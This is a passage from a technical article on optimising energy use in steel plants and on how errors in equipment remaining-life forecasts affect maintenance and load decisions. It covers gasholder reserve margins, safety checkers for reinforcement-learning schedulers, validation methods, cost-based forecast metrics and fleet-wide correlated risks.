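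Jiang and colleagues computed a schedule using 1,000 historical data points from their Chinese plant, but did not try it there. In their calculated worst case, the plant met all its demands without flaring any gas, though more boilers and generating units had to run. *Optimal operations*, from the supplier Fuji Electric, also reports a calculated result. Its trial calculation for a steelworks producing about 8 million tonnes of steel a year gives a 2.8% cut in the energy used to make oxygen.

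### Scheduling electric arc furnaces

An electric arc furnace melts scrap with an electric current, one batch (called a "heat") at a time. Moving the heats that use the most electricity to hours when it is cheaper saves money even if total consumption stays the same.

*A Novel Approach to Energy Management in Electric Steelworks* (Colla, Dettori and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple scheduling method. Small neural networks, trained on records of 1,789 heats, estimate the power, energy and time each heat needs from its steel grade and scrap mix. The scheduler groups consecutive heats of the same grade into a block, because splitting a block disrupts casting. It then calculates the cost of every possible order of the blocks. A day rarely has more than five blocks, so there are usually at most 120 orders to compare. Colla and colleagues chose exhaustive search partly because operators can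 understand and trust it.

The researchers compared the scheduler's results with the operators' own schedules for four campaigns of about a day each. The calculated electricity cost fell by between 1% and 7%. The largest saving came on a day with a four-hour break that the scheduler could move, and the smallest on a day with only three blocks that needed similar amounts of energy. Both costs were modelled rather than taken from electricity bills. The operators' schedule is always one of the candidates, so the chosen schedule can't have a higher modelled cost, but its real cost can be higher. The models were least accurate at predicting how long a heat takes, and one slow heat can push the next into a more expensive hour, so a calculated saving of 1% could easily disappear. Four of the researchers work for Danieli Automation, a supplier to the steel industry.

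Paizulamu and colleagues simulated a larger plant with three production lines, each with an arc furnace, a ladle furnace that refines the molten steel, and a casting machine. The plant had to complete 54 heats a day and could draw on wind and solar power as well as the grid. The researchers trained the policy on 400 days of real price and weather-driven generation data. On 15 further days, its electricity cost averaged $29,423 a day, 49.2% less than a schedule with a fixed production pace and 25.9% less than the rolling mixed-integer program.

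Both comparisons somewhat favor the policy. The fixed pace ignores prices, and the mixed-integer program planned only three hours ahead. The policy received the same three-hour forecasts, but it had also learned in training what usually happens later in the day. A program with a longer horizon might have narrowed the gap. The team also used the 15 days to monitor training, so the test was not fully independent.

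Two cases from neighbouring industries help put these figures in proportion. At an Evonik chemical plant, daily steam use fell by an average of 6% after operators began using a dashboard with model-based advice, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*. The advice was on running a distillation process, not on dispatch. Clase and Lloyd (2026), in *Optimization through Automated Decision Support in District Cooling*, simulated a better choice of chillers for the cooling network in Gothenburg, Sweden, and calculated savings of up to 41.69% in summer.

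| Study | Kind of evidence | Compared with | Result | Who was involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machado and colleagues | Measured, six hours | Adjacent period | 17% less natural gas at one mixing station | Supplier and steelmaker |
| Chemical Processing | Measured, before and after | Operation before the dashboard | 6% less steam | The plant's owner |
| Colla and colleagues | Calculated for four real campaigns | Operators' schedules | 1–7% lower electricity cost | University and supplier |
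| Fuji Electric | Trial calculation | Conventional operation | 2.8% less energy for oxygen | Supplier |
| Paizulamu and colleagues | Simulated, 15 days | Fixed pace; rolling program | 49.2%; 25.9% lower electricity cost | Universities |
| Clase and Lloyd | Simulated on 2025 conditions | Actual chiller operation | Up to 41.69% less electricity in summer | University and energy company |

The two largest savings are both simulated. A manager who expects a similar cut in the plant's own bill will probably be disappointed.

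### Room in the gasholder

A gasholder contains 60,000 cubic metres and has an upper limit of 90,000. The forecast is a net inflow of 20,000 over the next two hours, which would bring the holder to 80,000. If the inflow is 15,000 more than forecast, the holder would reach 95,000 and exceed its limit. The schedule must therefore free at least 5,000 cubic metres in advance, for example by burning more gas in the boiler.

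| Actual net inflow | Level with no action | Level after freeing 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (forecast too high) | 65,000 | 60,000 |
| 20,000 (forecast correct) | 80,000 | 75,000 |
| 35,000 (forecast too low) | 95,000 | 90,000 |

If the boiler can burn an extra 4,000 cubic metres an hour, it needs 75 minutes to free 5,000 cubic metres, so it has to start within the first 45 minutes. An operator who waits to see whether the forecast was wrong may have too little time left.

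The holder can also be fuller during the two hours than at the end. Converter gas arrives in bursts, so the level might rise by 30,000 to 90,000 in the first hour, leaving no room for error, then fall to 80,000 in the second. The optimiser has to check the level against the limit at intervals short enough to catch each burst.

### Reserves, chances and worst cases

The simplest protection is a reserve margin. The engineer subtracts the largest forecast error the plan should withstand, here 15,000, from the true limit of 90,000 and gives the optimiser 75,000 as its upper limit. The plan then keeps the holder below 90,000 as long as the error stays within 15,000. The engineer should base the margin on past errors over the same two-hour horizon, since forecasts usually get worse further ahead.

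A chance constraint replaces the fixed reserve with a permitted probability. The optimiser must find a plan whose chance of exceeding 90,000 is at most, say, 1%. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 7,500, this requires a reserve of about 17,400, so the plan must free 7,400. At a permitted chance of 5%, it must free only about 2,300.

A day contains twelve two-hour windows, so if every plan used the full 1% chance allowed, the holder would exceed the limit about once every eight days. If the true standard deviation were 10,000, the chance in each window would be about 4%, and the holder would exceed the limit about once every two days. A chance constraint therefore keeps the number of alarms down, but the plant still needs the automatic protection behind it.

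Robust optimisation requires the plan to work for every error within a defined set, however unlikely. Jiang and colleagues built this set from quantile forecasts, which gave low, middle and high estimates for each of the next eight periods. They limited the total deviation across the eight periods to the equivalent of four full deviations, because assuming the highest possible inflow in all eight would have been very cautious and expensive.

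In the gasholder example, each of eight 15-minute periods could bring up to 3,750 more gas than forecast. A budget of four covers an excess of 15,000, and the guarantee holds for every case within that set. But gas forecasts often err in the same direction for hours, for example when a furnace runs faster than planned. Eight full deviations would fall outside the guarantee, adding 30,000 and taking the holder to 105,000 even after the plan had freed 5,000.

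A subtler weakness of two-stage models of this kind is that they may pass a schedule that leaves the operator with no safe response. The optimiser commits to which units will run, then calculates the best gas flows for a worst case in which the supply for all eight periods is known in advance. A real operator learns the supply one period at a time and may already have burned gas that is needed later.

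### Correcting the output

All of these methods build the limits into the search. A reinforcement-learning policy has no built-in limits, so its designers usually begin by penalising violations during training. Paizulamu and colleagues tested penalties alone. Molten steel cools if it waits too long between stages, and they set a simulated penalty of thousands of dollars for each batch lost this way. The policy's reward rose during training, but mainly because it started fewer batches and used less electricity. On the test days, it never met the daily quota, and its process-loss rate was 72.1%.

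The usual remedy is to correct each output to the nearest allowed action before it is carried out. If the policy's output is for the boiler to burn 30,000 cubic metres an hour and the maximum is 20,000, the software sends 20,000. For on/off decisions, Paizulamu and colleagues measure nearness by how many switches would have to change. Their method takes any weight the policy gives to a forbidden combination and moves it mostly to allowed combinations that differ by only a few switches. With this correction, the same kind of policy completed every quota and lost no heats.

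Correcting one action at a time guarantees only that this action is allowed. It could still lead to a state in which nothing is allowed. Paizulamu and colleagues therefore proved that their method always leaves at least one allowed next step, provided that the processing times satisfy two conditions:

1. Refining a heat never takes longer than the shortest time for melting the next one. In their plant these times are 30 and 40 minutes.
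2. Refining and casting a heat together never take longer than the shortest melting time plus the longest refining time of the next heat. These add up to 60 and 70 minutes.

Both conditions hold with ten minutes to spare. If a fault slows the casting machine from 30 minutes to 45, the first total in the second condition rises to 75 minutes and the proof no longer applies. The zero losses in the simulation are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the simulator used the same timings as the correction rules.

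Such a correction may not cover every limit. In this plant, the grid contract sets a threshold of 100 megawatts and there is a daily production quota, but breaking either limit only adds a penalty to the cost. When the team raised the forecast error to 50%, production fell to about 50 heats on a few days. Paizulamu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Grid-Friendly Tie-Line Power Shaping*, simulated a similar plant with battery and hydrogen storage. They blocked forbidden production steps and corrected storage commands to the feasible range, and the simulation had no production failures. Time above the contracted grid demand fell by 98.64% and excess ramping fell by 96.91%, but the plant still broke both limits occasionally.

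### A separate checker

An independent checker examines each recommendation from the optimiser or policy and rejects any that breaks a rule. The "runtime shield" in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) simulates one step ahead and rejects any action that would overload a power line. The policy learns only from rewards and is not given the limits. This separation lets engineers retrain the policy without changing the rules, and an inspector can review a short list of rules far more easily than a neural network.

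Checking only one step ahead may not be enough for a gasholder. Suppose the flare is out of service, the holder is at 88,000 and rising by 1,500 every five minutes, and the boiler takes 20 minutes to increase its gas use. A check five minutes ahead predicts 89,500 and approves a plan that leaves the boiler's gas use unchanged. At the next check, every available action takes the holder over 90,000. The check has to look at least as far ahead as the slowest response takes, which here is 20 minutes. A 20-minute check would have required more boiler load once the holder reached 84,000.

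The checker also needs inputs that are independent of the optimiser's. If both use the same level sensor and inflow forecast, one fault can cause errors in both. A better rule for the gasholder uses a second level gauge and assumes the highest inflow the converters can physically produce. Even then, the checker is ordinary software and does not replace the safety instrumented system.

### When the plant model is wrong

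The expected net inflow of 20,000 cubic metres might be the difference between 120,000 entering the holder and 100,000 leaving it. If the inflow meter reads 10% low, the true inflow is about 133,300. The extra 13,300 leaves only about 1,700 of the 15,000 reserve to cover ordinary forecast error.

The faulty meter affects each method differently. The error uses up almost all of the fixed reserve. The chance constraint still gives a 1% probability of breaking the limit, because it calculates that probability around the wrong average. The robust plan covers a set of inflows that may no longer include the true one. The correction step picks the nearest action allowed in the model, but that action may break the plant's actual limits. A checker avoids the problem only if it doesn't depend on the faulty meter.

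Replanning from the measured level starts each new plan from the right volume, but the next two-hour forecast still contains the same error. The plant can detect the error by comparing the predicted change in level with the measured change after every period. Random errors go both ways and partly cancel out, but a gap that keeps the same sign for a whole shift usually means that a meter, a valve or the model is faulty. Operators should widen the reserve until an engineer finds the cause.

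### Testing a schedule before anyone follows it

Validation usually begins with replay, which is similar to back-testing a life model. The software should schedule past days using only the forecasts available at the time, and the team checks each schedule against the limits. Paizulamu and colleagues instead created test forecasts by adding random errors to the true values. Those errors average zero, whereas a real forecast can be too low all afternoon.

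Replay is good at exposing software that crashes on missing data, takes too long or recommends impossible actions. It is much weaker as evidence of savings or safety, because the record contains only the consequences of what operators did. If they flared gas at 2 p.m., the historian holds the gas levels that followed, but not what would have happened if the boiler had burned that gas. A model has to estimate whether the steam pressure would have risen, the turbine would have tripped or a furnace operator would have reacted to the change.

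Clase and Lloyd faced this problem in Gothenburg. They fitted a performance model to each chiller using data from 2025, then used the models to estimate how much electricity a different combination of chillers would have needed under the same conditions. The estimates are most reliable for loads at which the chillers often ran, but an optimiser may choose combinations that operators rarely or never tried.

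Optimisation also exaggerates savings because it tends to pick schedules whose costs the model underestimates. If ten schedules would each really cost €100,000, and the model's estimates have a standard deviation of €5,000, the lowest estimate will be about €92,000 on average. The software will then show a saving of about 8% that the plant won't receive. The same effect applies to limits, since a schedule can look attractive because the model underestimates how full the holder will get.

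Engineers can use a simulator to try different actions and dangerous events, but it should not be the same model that the optimiser uses, because both would then contain the same mistakes and the test would be too easy to pass. The most useful stress cases are events that happen faster than the software replans. For example, if a furnace that burns 30,000 cubic metres of gas an hour stops suddenly, the gas holder's normal net inflow rises from 10,000 to 40,000 cubic metres an hour. Operators then have about 22 minutes before the holder reaches its limit if it contains 75,000 cubic metres, or 15 minutes if it contains 80,000. If the software updates its advice every half hour, the next schedule comes too late in both cases, and the ordinary control system has to open the flare.

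The team should also simulate the opposite case, where a furnace that supplies gas stops and the holder runs down towards its lower limit. It can also test a frozen level reading, a sudden jump in the electricity price, and the loss of production data. Losing production data is a real concern because the batch-synchronising system caused trouble in the Rio de Janeiro test.

The next step is shadow running, in which the tool produces forecasts and schedules from live data but nobody follows its advice. This tests the forecasts and shows how often the schedules would have come close to a limit. Machado and colleagues monitored their models offline in this way before integrating the tool into production, and used the results to find deviations and recalibrate. Because nobody follows the advice, shadow running can't show how the plant would have responded, which is also the main weakness of replay.

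Only a controlled trial can show whether the tool improves on usual practice. For several weeks, the plant could randomly assign each shift to follow either the tool or the operators' usual practice, then compare fuel use, power output, flaring and how close the plant came to each limit. A single six-hour test might fall in a period of easy production, but random assignment makes it unlikely that all the tool's shifts would. Operators would still approve each action and could stop the trial at any time.

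### The fallback schedule

The plant also needs a fallback schedule for when the software fails, the data are too old or the checker rejects every plan. For arc furnaces, this can be the operators' original sequence. For the gasholder, it can be a fixed rule that keeps the boiler at a steady load and sends converter gas to the flare once the level passes 80,000. This rule will waste some gas, but operators can follow it without a forecast.

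The last approved schedule is often a poor fallback. It suited the holder level and furnace timings when it was approved, but may be wrong after a sudden stop. Engineers should therefore test the fallback from many starting points, including a nearly full holder, and with equipment out of service. The rule that relies on the flare does not work while the flare is under repair, so the optimiser then needs a lower holder limit to give the boiler alone time to bring the level down.

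## How does an error in a life estimate reach maintenance and operating decisions?

A forecast of a compressor's remaining life affects when it stops for repair, and the energy schedule affects how fast it wears. Between the sensor reading and the repair, a planner chooses a shutdown, a buyer orders a replacement bearing, and a scheduler decides how hard the machine can run until then. An error in the forecast can disappear or grow at any of these steps.

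### From the sensor to the repair date

Suppose a compressor bearing vibrates at 5.5 millimetres per second, its limit is 7, and the vibration rises by 0.05 a day. The bearing has 30 days left. If the sensor reads 5% low, the model receives a level of about 5.2 and a daily rise of 0.0475, and it forecasts 37 days. The 5% sensor error therefore makes the life estimate about 25% too long. The overestimate stays at about seven days as the bearing wears, so the model forecasts 17 days when 10 remain, and 7 days when the vibration has already reached the limit.

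Averaging many readings reduces random noise, but it does nothing here because every reading is low by the same proportion.

Usage counters have similar faults. In the Scania truck records that Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues (2024) describe in *SCANIA Component X dataset*, a software update can restart an engine's counters from zero. Scania corrects most such faults afterwards, but perhaps not all. In *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X*, Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026) still found brief dips and lasting downward steps in the published data, and repaired the steps by adding back the lost amount. A counter that loses 1,000 engine hours makes a part look 1,000 hours younger than it is. Software can easily detect a fall in a counter that should only rise, but a false jump upwards is harder to detect because it looks like hard use.

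Whether the seven-day error matters depends on when the plant shuts down. Suppose the planner books the repair for the last shutdown before the forecast end of life. If the plant shuts down on days 25 and 60, estimates of 30 and 37 days both lead to a repair on day 25. If it shuts down on days 25 and 35, the overestimate moves the repair to day 35, five days after the vibration has passed its limit.

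Most forecasts are far enough from a decision threshold that a moderate error doesn't change the decision. Sharma tested a rule that calls for servicing when an engine's predicted remaining life falls to 30 cycles. The rule gave the wrong decision for only four of a hundred simulated engines, even though the predictions were typically off by about 16 cycles. An engine with 100 cycles left stays in service whether the model predicts 84 or 116. But if an engine has 25 cycles left, overestimating by six puts the prediction above 30, and the engine isn't serviced when it should be.

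An error in a life estimate also changes the estimated risk of failure before a fixed date. Suppose a forecast gives a mean time to failure of 40 days, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 10 days. If the mean should have been 35 days, the chance of failure before day 10 is 0.6% instead of 0.1%, and the chance before day 25 is 16% instead of 7%.

An error is also harder to correct when few shutdowns remain. A plant that can stop the compressor every week can act on next week's forecast. If day 25 is the last planned stop for a year, the planner has to decide by then or pay for a special shutdown. The decision may be due even earlier if parts have to be ordered. If a new bearing takes 20 days to arrive, a better forecast on day 10 comes too late for a replacement on day 25.

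### When to order the spare

The review *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) lists spare-part stocks among the factors that a maintenance schedule must balance, along with costs, available staff and production plans. Ordering a part too early ties up money and storage space, while ordering it too late can leave a plant with a worn-out machine and no part to repair it.

*A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance* (Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues, 2023) gives illustrative costs for ordering a part too late or too early. A planned replacement costs 100, each cycle spent waiting for a part costs 10, and each cycle a part spends in storage costs 1. A new part takes 20 cycles to arrive, and the operator makes a decision every 10 cycles.

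One simulated engine would have failed after 200 cycles. The software ordered a replacement part at cycle 170 for arrival at cycle 190, but scheduled the replacement for cycle 180. The engine therefore stood idle for ten cycles at a cost of 100, as much as the replacement. The life forecast was good enough to avoid a failure, but the engine had to wait because the replacement rule did not check whether the part had arrived.

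Waiting for a part costs ten times as much as storing one, so it makes sense to order a part on much weaker evidence than a replacement requires. Kamariotis and colleagues tuned the two rules on their training engines and found it best to order once the predicted chance of needing a part within 30 cycles reached 11%, and to replace once the predicted chance of failure within 10 cycles reached 50%. A plant that uses one alarm level for both decisions will probably order too late or replace too early.

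### Judging a forecast by the cost it causes

Researchers have long known that the most accurate model may not be the cheapest to follow. Spiegel, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning for Predictive Maintenance*, warned that choosing the model with the best standard accuracy score could increase maintenance costs. Kamariotis and colleagues turned this point into a metric for life forecasts. It applies a maintenance rule to the forecasts for a set of machines with known failure dates, and calculates the long-run cost per unit of time:

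R = average maintenance cost per machine / average time in service

It then compares R with the cost under perfect forecasts, where the crew replaces every machine at the last opportunity before it fails:

M = (R − R_perfect) / R_perfect

M is 0 when following the forecasts costs the same as following perfect ones. Suppose ten bearings would each last 200 days, and a failure costs ten times as much as a planned replacement. If the crew follows one model and replaces all ten on day 180, M is 11%. If it follows another, replaces nine on day 195 and lets the tenth fail, M is 94%, even though the crew used more of the bearings' lives.

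The metric, M, scores a forecast together with the rule for acting on it. Kamariotis and colleagues trained four models on 80 of NASA's simulated engines and tested them on 20 others, with a failure costing ten times as much as a planned replacement. The best model was an LSTM network. With a simple rule based on the chance of failure within the next ten cycles, its M was 1.6% and no engine failed. With a more elaborate rule based on the whole predicted distribution, the same type of network scored 4.8%, because the crew would have replaced some engines one decision date earlier.

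*Leaf It to Renewal* (2025) notes that companies also prefer simple rules in practice because the decisions of a deep reinforcement-learning system are hard to inspect, which is a serious drawback where safety is at stake.

Even with a simple rule, a small change in the replacement threshold can lead to failures and sharply raise costs. In one case, where a failure cost a hundred times as much as a planned replacement, the cheapest policy was to replace an engine when the network's estimated chance of imminent failure reached 85%. Raising the threshold to 90% let two of the 80 training engines fail. Those two failures alone would raise the average cost per engine from 1 to about 3.5 times the cost of a planned replacement.

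The network overstated the probability of failure, and the high threshold of 85% corrected for this. If engineers retrain the network so that its probabilities are accurate but leave the threshold at 85%, the rule will not trigger until failure is very likely. They therefore need to retest the threshold whenever the model changes.

Like other scores, M needs failure data, and Kamariotis and colleagues found that 20 engines were too few for a reliable estimate. M also assumes that a failure is obvious when it happens, which is untrue of a pipe thinning under its insulation. The bigger problem for safety is that M can improve even when more machines fail, if the savings elsewhere are large enough. A plant should first set the highest acceptable chance of a dangerous failure, then use M only to choose among the options that stay within that limit.

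### Training a model for the decision

Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting equipment life accurately, regardless of how the plant will use the prediction. *Toward Decision-Oriented Prognostics* (Xie, Abdin and Fang, 2025) constructs an example in which two equally inaccurate forecasts led to different maintenance costs. Both forecasts also led to better decisions with a 2% error than with a 1% error. This can happen because repairs take place on fixed dates. A small improvement in the wrong part of the forecast may move a repair from a good date to a bad one, while a larger error in another part may not change the date at all.

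Their alternative starts with a normally trained network and then adjusts it to reduce maintenance costs. Fixed repair dates make this difficult because a tiny change in the forecast usually leaves the cost unchanged but occasionally makes it jump. The software therefore adds random variations to each forecast, calculates the cost of the decision each variation would lead to, and adjusts the network towards forecasts that lead to cheaper decisions.

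Xie and colleagues tried this on a hundred simulated engines with a repair date every five cycles. A planned repair cost 50 and a failure 200, with smaller charges for wasted life and for delay after a failure. They tested two decision rules, one that picked the date with the lowest expected cost and one that picked the latest date with a predicted failure risk of at most 1%. The table shows averages over 100 training runs, measured on the same engines that the networks learned from:

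| Decision rule | Final training aimed at | Average error in life, in cycles | Extra cost compared with the best decision in hindsight | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | Accuracy | 9.6 | 22.9 | 1.6% |
| Lowest expected cost | Cost | 9.3 | 21.9 | 1.3% |
| At most 1% risk | Accuracy | 9.6 | 30.9 | 0.0% |
| At most 1% risk | Cost | 12.2 | 22.3 | 1.1% |

Under the 1% rule, training the network for cost made its life estimates worse but the resulting decisions much cheaper, because they allowed failures that the original network had avoided. The original network was more cautious than the rule required, so the change counts as an improvement if 1% is an acceptable risk. If the plant had chosen 1% loosely and was relying on the extra caution, the retraining would have removed an undocumented safety margin.

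On 20 engines not used to train the networks, the cost-trained version again saved money on average, but under the lowest-cost rule its failure rate was slightly higher, at 2.3% compared with 2.0%. A difference that small could be due to chance, but a developer who trains a model for cost should still report failures separately, because total cost can fall even when failures rise.

### Scania's trucks and unequal costs

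The Scania data allow a test on real equipment, covering one unnamed engine component in 33,641 trucks. For each truck in the test set, a model estimates how close the component is to failure, from class 0 (more than 48 time steps away) to class 4 (six or fewer). The company's experts set the cost of each error. An unnecessary workshop check costs 7 to 10 units, while missing a failing truck or raising the alarm too late costs 200 to 500.

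These costs justify a very sensitive alarm. If a needless check costs 10 and a missed imminent failure costs 500, a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure exceeds 10/510, or about 2%. *Cost-Sensitive Deep Learning for Scania Component X* similarly uses the cost table to choose the threshold that turns a risk score into a decision.

Only 142 of the 5,045 test trucks were in classes 1 to 4. These are the total costs for two simple policies and two recent models:

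| Policy | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Treat every truck as healthy | 56,100 |
| Treat every truck as about to fail | 49,671 |
| Dimidov and colleagues | 37,733 |
| Kim and Kim | 36,314 |

Dimidov and colleagues list an earlier competition entry with a cost of 49,671, the same as sending every truck to the workshop. Their own model did clearly better, but it still flagged 3,147 of the 4,903 healthy trucks. It put 3,052 trucks in the most urgent class, and only 51 belonged there. Needless checks made up 82% of the model's total cost. Dimidov and colleagues acknowledge that so many false alarms make predictive maintenance more like routine servicing.

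The ranking depends heavily on the price of a check. If each needless check cost twice as much, following this model would cost about 68,700, more than ignoring it. A developer would then choose a higher alarm threshold. A plant can't use a model tuned to another company's costs unchanged, because opening a refinery compressor for inspection may cost much more, relative to the cost of a failure, than checking a truck does.

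Kim and Kim (2026), in *Two-Stage LightGBM Framework for Cost-Sensitive Prediction of Impending Failures of Component X*, used a model that first separates healthy trucks from faulty ones and then grades the faults. It reached a lower total cost than the model of Dimidov and colleagues, but it recognised only 77% of the trucks in the most urgent class, those closest to breakdown, compared with 85% for the other model. Its total cost was lower by only 1,419 units, and missing three more of those trucks would add 1,500 units, which would erase the advantage.

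In the benchmark, Scania labels a component as failed if a workshop repaired or replaced it, so some "failures" may have been precautionary replacements. The company may also have altered the repair rates before publication to protect confidential information. The totals are useful for comparing models, but they don't show what a fleet would save.

### Planning for the worst cases

A workshop that can repair only a few machines at a time cannot act on thousands of flags at once, so the planner has to decide which machines to repair first. The plan with the lowest average cost may leave a small chance of a very expensive outcome.

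Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures that danger. At the 90% level, it is the average cost in the worst 10% of cases. Suppose one schedule costs 20 in all of a hundred equally likely futures, and another costs 10 in 95 of them and 200 in the other five. The second has the lower average, 19.5, so a planner who looks only at averages would choose it. But its worst ten futures are five at 200 and five at 10, so its CVaR is 105, compared with 20 for the first.

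In *Regime-Dependent Value of CVaR in Preventive Maintenance Scheduling under RUL Uncertainty*, Baranowski and Bauer (2026) tested when it helps to plan with this measure. They simulated four machines over six periods, with room for one, two or three repairs per period. One planner minimised expected cost, and the other minimised expected cost plus half the CVaR. The problem was small enough for a computer to try every possible schedule (at most 2,401). They then compared the two chosen schedules on 2,000 new scenarios.

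They repeated this ten times for each of five levels of uncertainty in the life estimates. A higher level meant that the estimates were less reliable about which machines would fail first, not that the machines were in worse condition.

| Uncertainty | Effect on CVaR of planning with it |
|---|---|
| Very low | Less benefit than at the next level |
| Low to medium | 13.4% lower with two or three repairs per period |
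| Medium | Lower on average with two or three repairs per period, but inconsistent |
| Medium to high | 6.8% lower with three repairs per period, but inconsistent |
| High | Between 0.5% lower and 0.4% higher |

In the best case, with three repairs per period, the protection added only 0.2 units to the expected cost. The planner achieved this by moving more than half of the repairs to different periods. Baranowski and Bauer suggest that when the estimates are very good, ordinary planning already puts the most urgent machines first. When the estimates are very poor, neither planner can identify the urgent machines, and with three repairs per period both produced identical schedules. With only one repair per period, the schedule could not be rearranged much.

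A plant with unreliable life estimates therefore can't fix them with a more cautious planning formula. It would do better to improve the estimates, inspect more often or add repair capacity. The 13.4% comes from the most favourable of 15 combinations in an invented fleet, so it illustrates the mechanism but shouldn't be used to set a savings target.

*Optimization of Predictive Maintenance Schedules under Uncertainty* (Baranowski and Bauer, 2026) reports a far larger effect from combining sources of information in an earlier simulation. A plan based on age, usage and estimated life together had an expected cost of 149, compared with 1,132 for a rule based on estimated life alone and 917 for one based on age alone. The comparison overstates the combined plan's advantage, because the life-based rule used a trigger probability of 60% and on average scheduled repairs in period 8.6, compared with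 period 2 for the combined plan. But it shows that a rule based on estimated life can cost more than one based on age if its threshold is badly chosen.

### Wear costs and load limits

So far we have assumed that the load stays fixed while the planner chooses a repair date. In a real plant, the dispatch software may change the load every hour. One way to include the life estimate in the software's calculation is to assign a cost to wear.

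In the standard rating formula for ball bearings, life is inversely proportional to the cube of the load. Suppose replacing a bearing costs €60,000, including lost production, and the bearing lasts 600 days at normal load. Wear then costs €100 a day. At 110% of normal load, the bearing wears 1.1³ = 1.33 times as fast, so wear costs €133 a day. The dispatch software should raise the load only if the extra output is worth more than €33 a day.

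Now suppose the model overestimates the bearing's life at 1,200 days. The calculated wear cost halves, and the extra load seems worthwhile if the added output is worth more than €17 a day. If it is worth €25 a day, the software raises the load. This shortens the bearing's actual life from 600 days to about 450, which makes the 1,200-day forecast even less accurate.

If the life estimate is too low, the software puts less load on the machine, which then lasts longer and makes the original forecast look even more pessimistic than it was. Whether the estimate was too high or too low, engineers who later compare the forecast with the outcome need a record of the load. Without one, they may blame the model for a difference that the schedule caused.

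A wear cost is also a poor safeguard near the end of a bearing's life. It spreads the replacement cost evenly over that life, so an extra hour at high load adds the same cost for a new bearing as for one about to fail. When the electricity price is high enough, the optimiser will still choose high load. For a machine close to its limit, the plant needs a maximum load that the optimiser may not exceed at any electricity price.

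### A 10% increase in load

The bearing in the earlier example has a forecast life of 40 days, with a standard deviation of 10, and the plant plans to replace it at a shutdown on day 25. The forecast assumes normal load, but the energy scheduler, which uses separate software, raises the load by 10% to take advantage of high prices.

The mean life falls by a quarter, from 40 days to 30, and the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 7.5. Day 25 used to be 1.5 standard deviations below the mean and is now only 0.67 below it. If a planned repair costs 1 and a failure costs 10, the expected cost is 1 + 9p, where p is the chance of failure before the shutdown:

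| Load from today | Mean life | Standard deviation | Chance of failure before day 25 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55 days | 13.7 days | 1.5% | 1.1 |
| 100% | 40 days | 10 days | 7% | 1.6 |
| 110% | 30 days | 7.5 days | 25% | 3.3 |
| 120% | 23 days | 5.8 days | 63% | 6.6 |

The extra 10% of load has more than tripled the risk and doubled the expected cost. It makes economic sense only if 25 days of extra output are worth more than about 1.7 planned repairs, and it may be unacceptable on safety grounds however much the output is worth. Neither program has malfunctioned, but the maintenance screen still shows a 7% risk because its forecast assumes the compressor's earlier, lower load.

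The same calculation gives a load limit. To keep the chance of failure before day 25 at 5%, the compressor may run at no more than 98% of normal load. If the standard deviation is really 15 days, the limit should be 85%, so a plant that relies on the overconfident forecast will run the compressor too hard as well as too long.

The cube rule is a simplification for a worn bearing. Engineers developed it to rate the fatigue life of bearings in good condition, and damage may progress faster once pitting has begun. The load in the formula is the force on the bearing, which may not rise by 10% when the compressor's output does. The calculation also assumes that each day at 110% uses up 1.33 days of life at normal load, regardless of the bearing's history. An engineer should replace these assumptions with measurements from the machine where possible, but a rough load correction is still better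 than none.

### Errors that a whole fleet shares

Many plants keep a second compressor in case the first one fails. If each has a 7% chance of failing before the shutdown and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is about 0.49%. If the true risk is 25% for each because both have been running at a higher load than the model assumed, the chance of losing both is about 6.3%, or 13 times as high.

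Backups are especially prone to this kind of error because they tend to resemble the machines they protect. The two compressors may have bearings from the same batch and use the same lubricant, type of sensor and life model. A software update that resets one usage counter may reset both. A change of feedstock can wear both machines faster than the training data suggested. The maintenance screen then shows two reassuring forecasts that seem to confirm each other independently, although they contain the same mistake.

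One machine's failure can also directly hasten another's by increasing its load. If two compressors share the work equally and one stops, the other may have to take all of it. If that doubles the force on its bearing, the bearing's remaining life falls to an eighth under the cube rule. A bearing with 20 days left would then have two and a half, and a spare that takes 20 days to arrive would come too late.

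Both of Baranowski and Bauer's simulations generate each machine's future usage independently, so they leave out the case where one production plan raises usage across the whole fleet more than expected. Including it would make the worst cases more expensive and might make planning with CVaR more valuable than their results suggest, but that would need testing.

A planner can test for the problem by changing one assumption for every machine at once, such as shortening all life estimates by a quarter, and checking whether the plant could still run. If a machine and its backup would both fail under the same change, their repairs should not wait for the same shutdown. Replacing one bearing early gives up some of its usable life, but the workshop can then measure its wear and check the forecast for the other bearing while there is still time to act.

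### One plan for repairs and production

The most direct safeguard against the 25% risk in the example is to plan repairs and energy use together. The scheduler proposes a load for each day, the life model calculates the risk under that load, and the planner checks that risk against the repair date and the spare's delivery date. If the risk is too high, the plant can reduce the load, bring the repair forward or move the work to another machine. Running at 90% until day 25 would cut the risk from 7% to 1.5%, but a maintenance team working alone might not have that option.

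This requires a separate forecast for each proposed load instead of one number for the machine. If the compressor runs at normal load until day 15 and at 110% afterwards, the chance of failure before day 25 is 12%, compared with 25% if the higher load starts today. The software should record the assumed load with each forecast and withdraw the forecast when the actual load departs from it.

Few published life models can reliably predict how a change in operation would affect a machine's life. Xie and colleagues deliberately avoided data with several operating conditions, partly because the operator's decisions would then change the uncertainty being forecast. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) comes closer. Using data that include Scania's trucks, it searches for changes to a machine's recent adjustable readings that would lengthen its predicted life. But those changes may not lengthen its actual life. If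 operators usually reduce the load on machines that are already failing, a model could learn to associate low load with short life and recommend raising the load when it should be reduced. Engineers should check such advice against the physics of the damage or in a controlled trial.

Plants also need a limit on postponement, because delays that are each reasonable can add up to too much risk. If a crew postpones a bearing repair four times and accepts a 7% chance of failure each time, the total chance of failure is about 25%. Each decision looks the same as the last, and the bearing's survival so far may make the next delay easier to justify.

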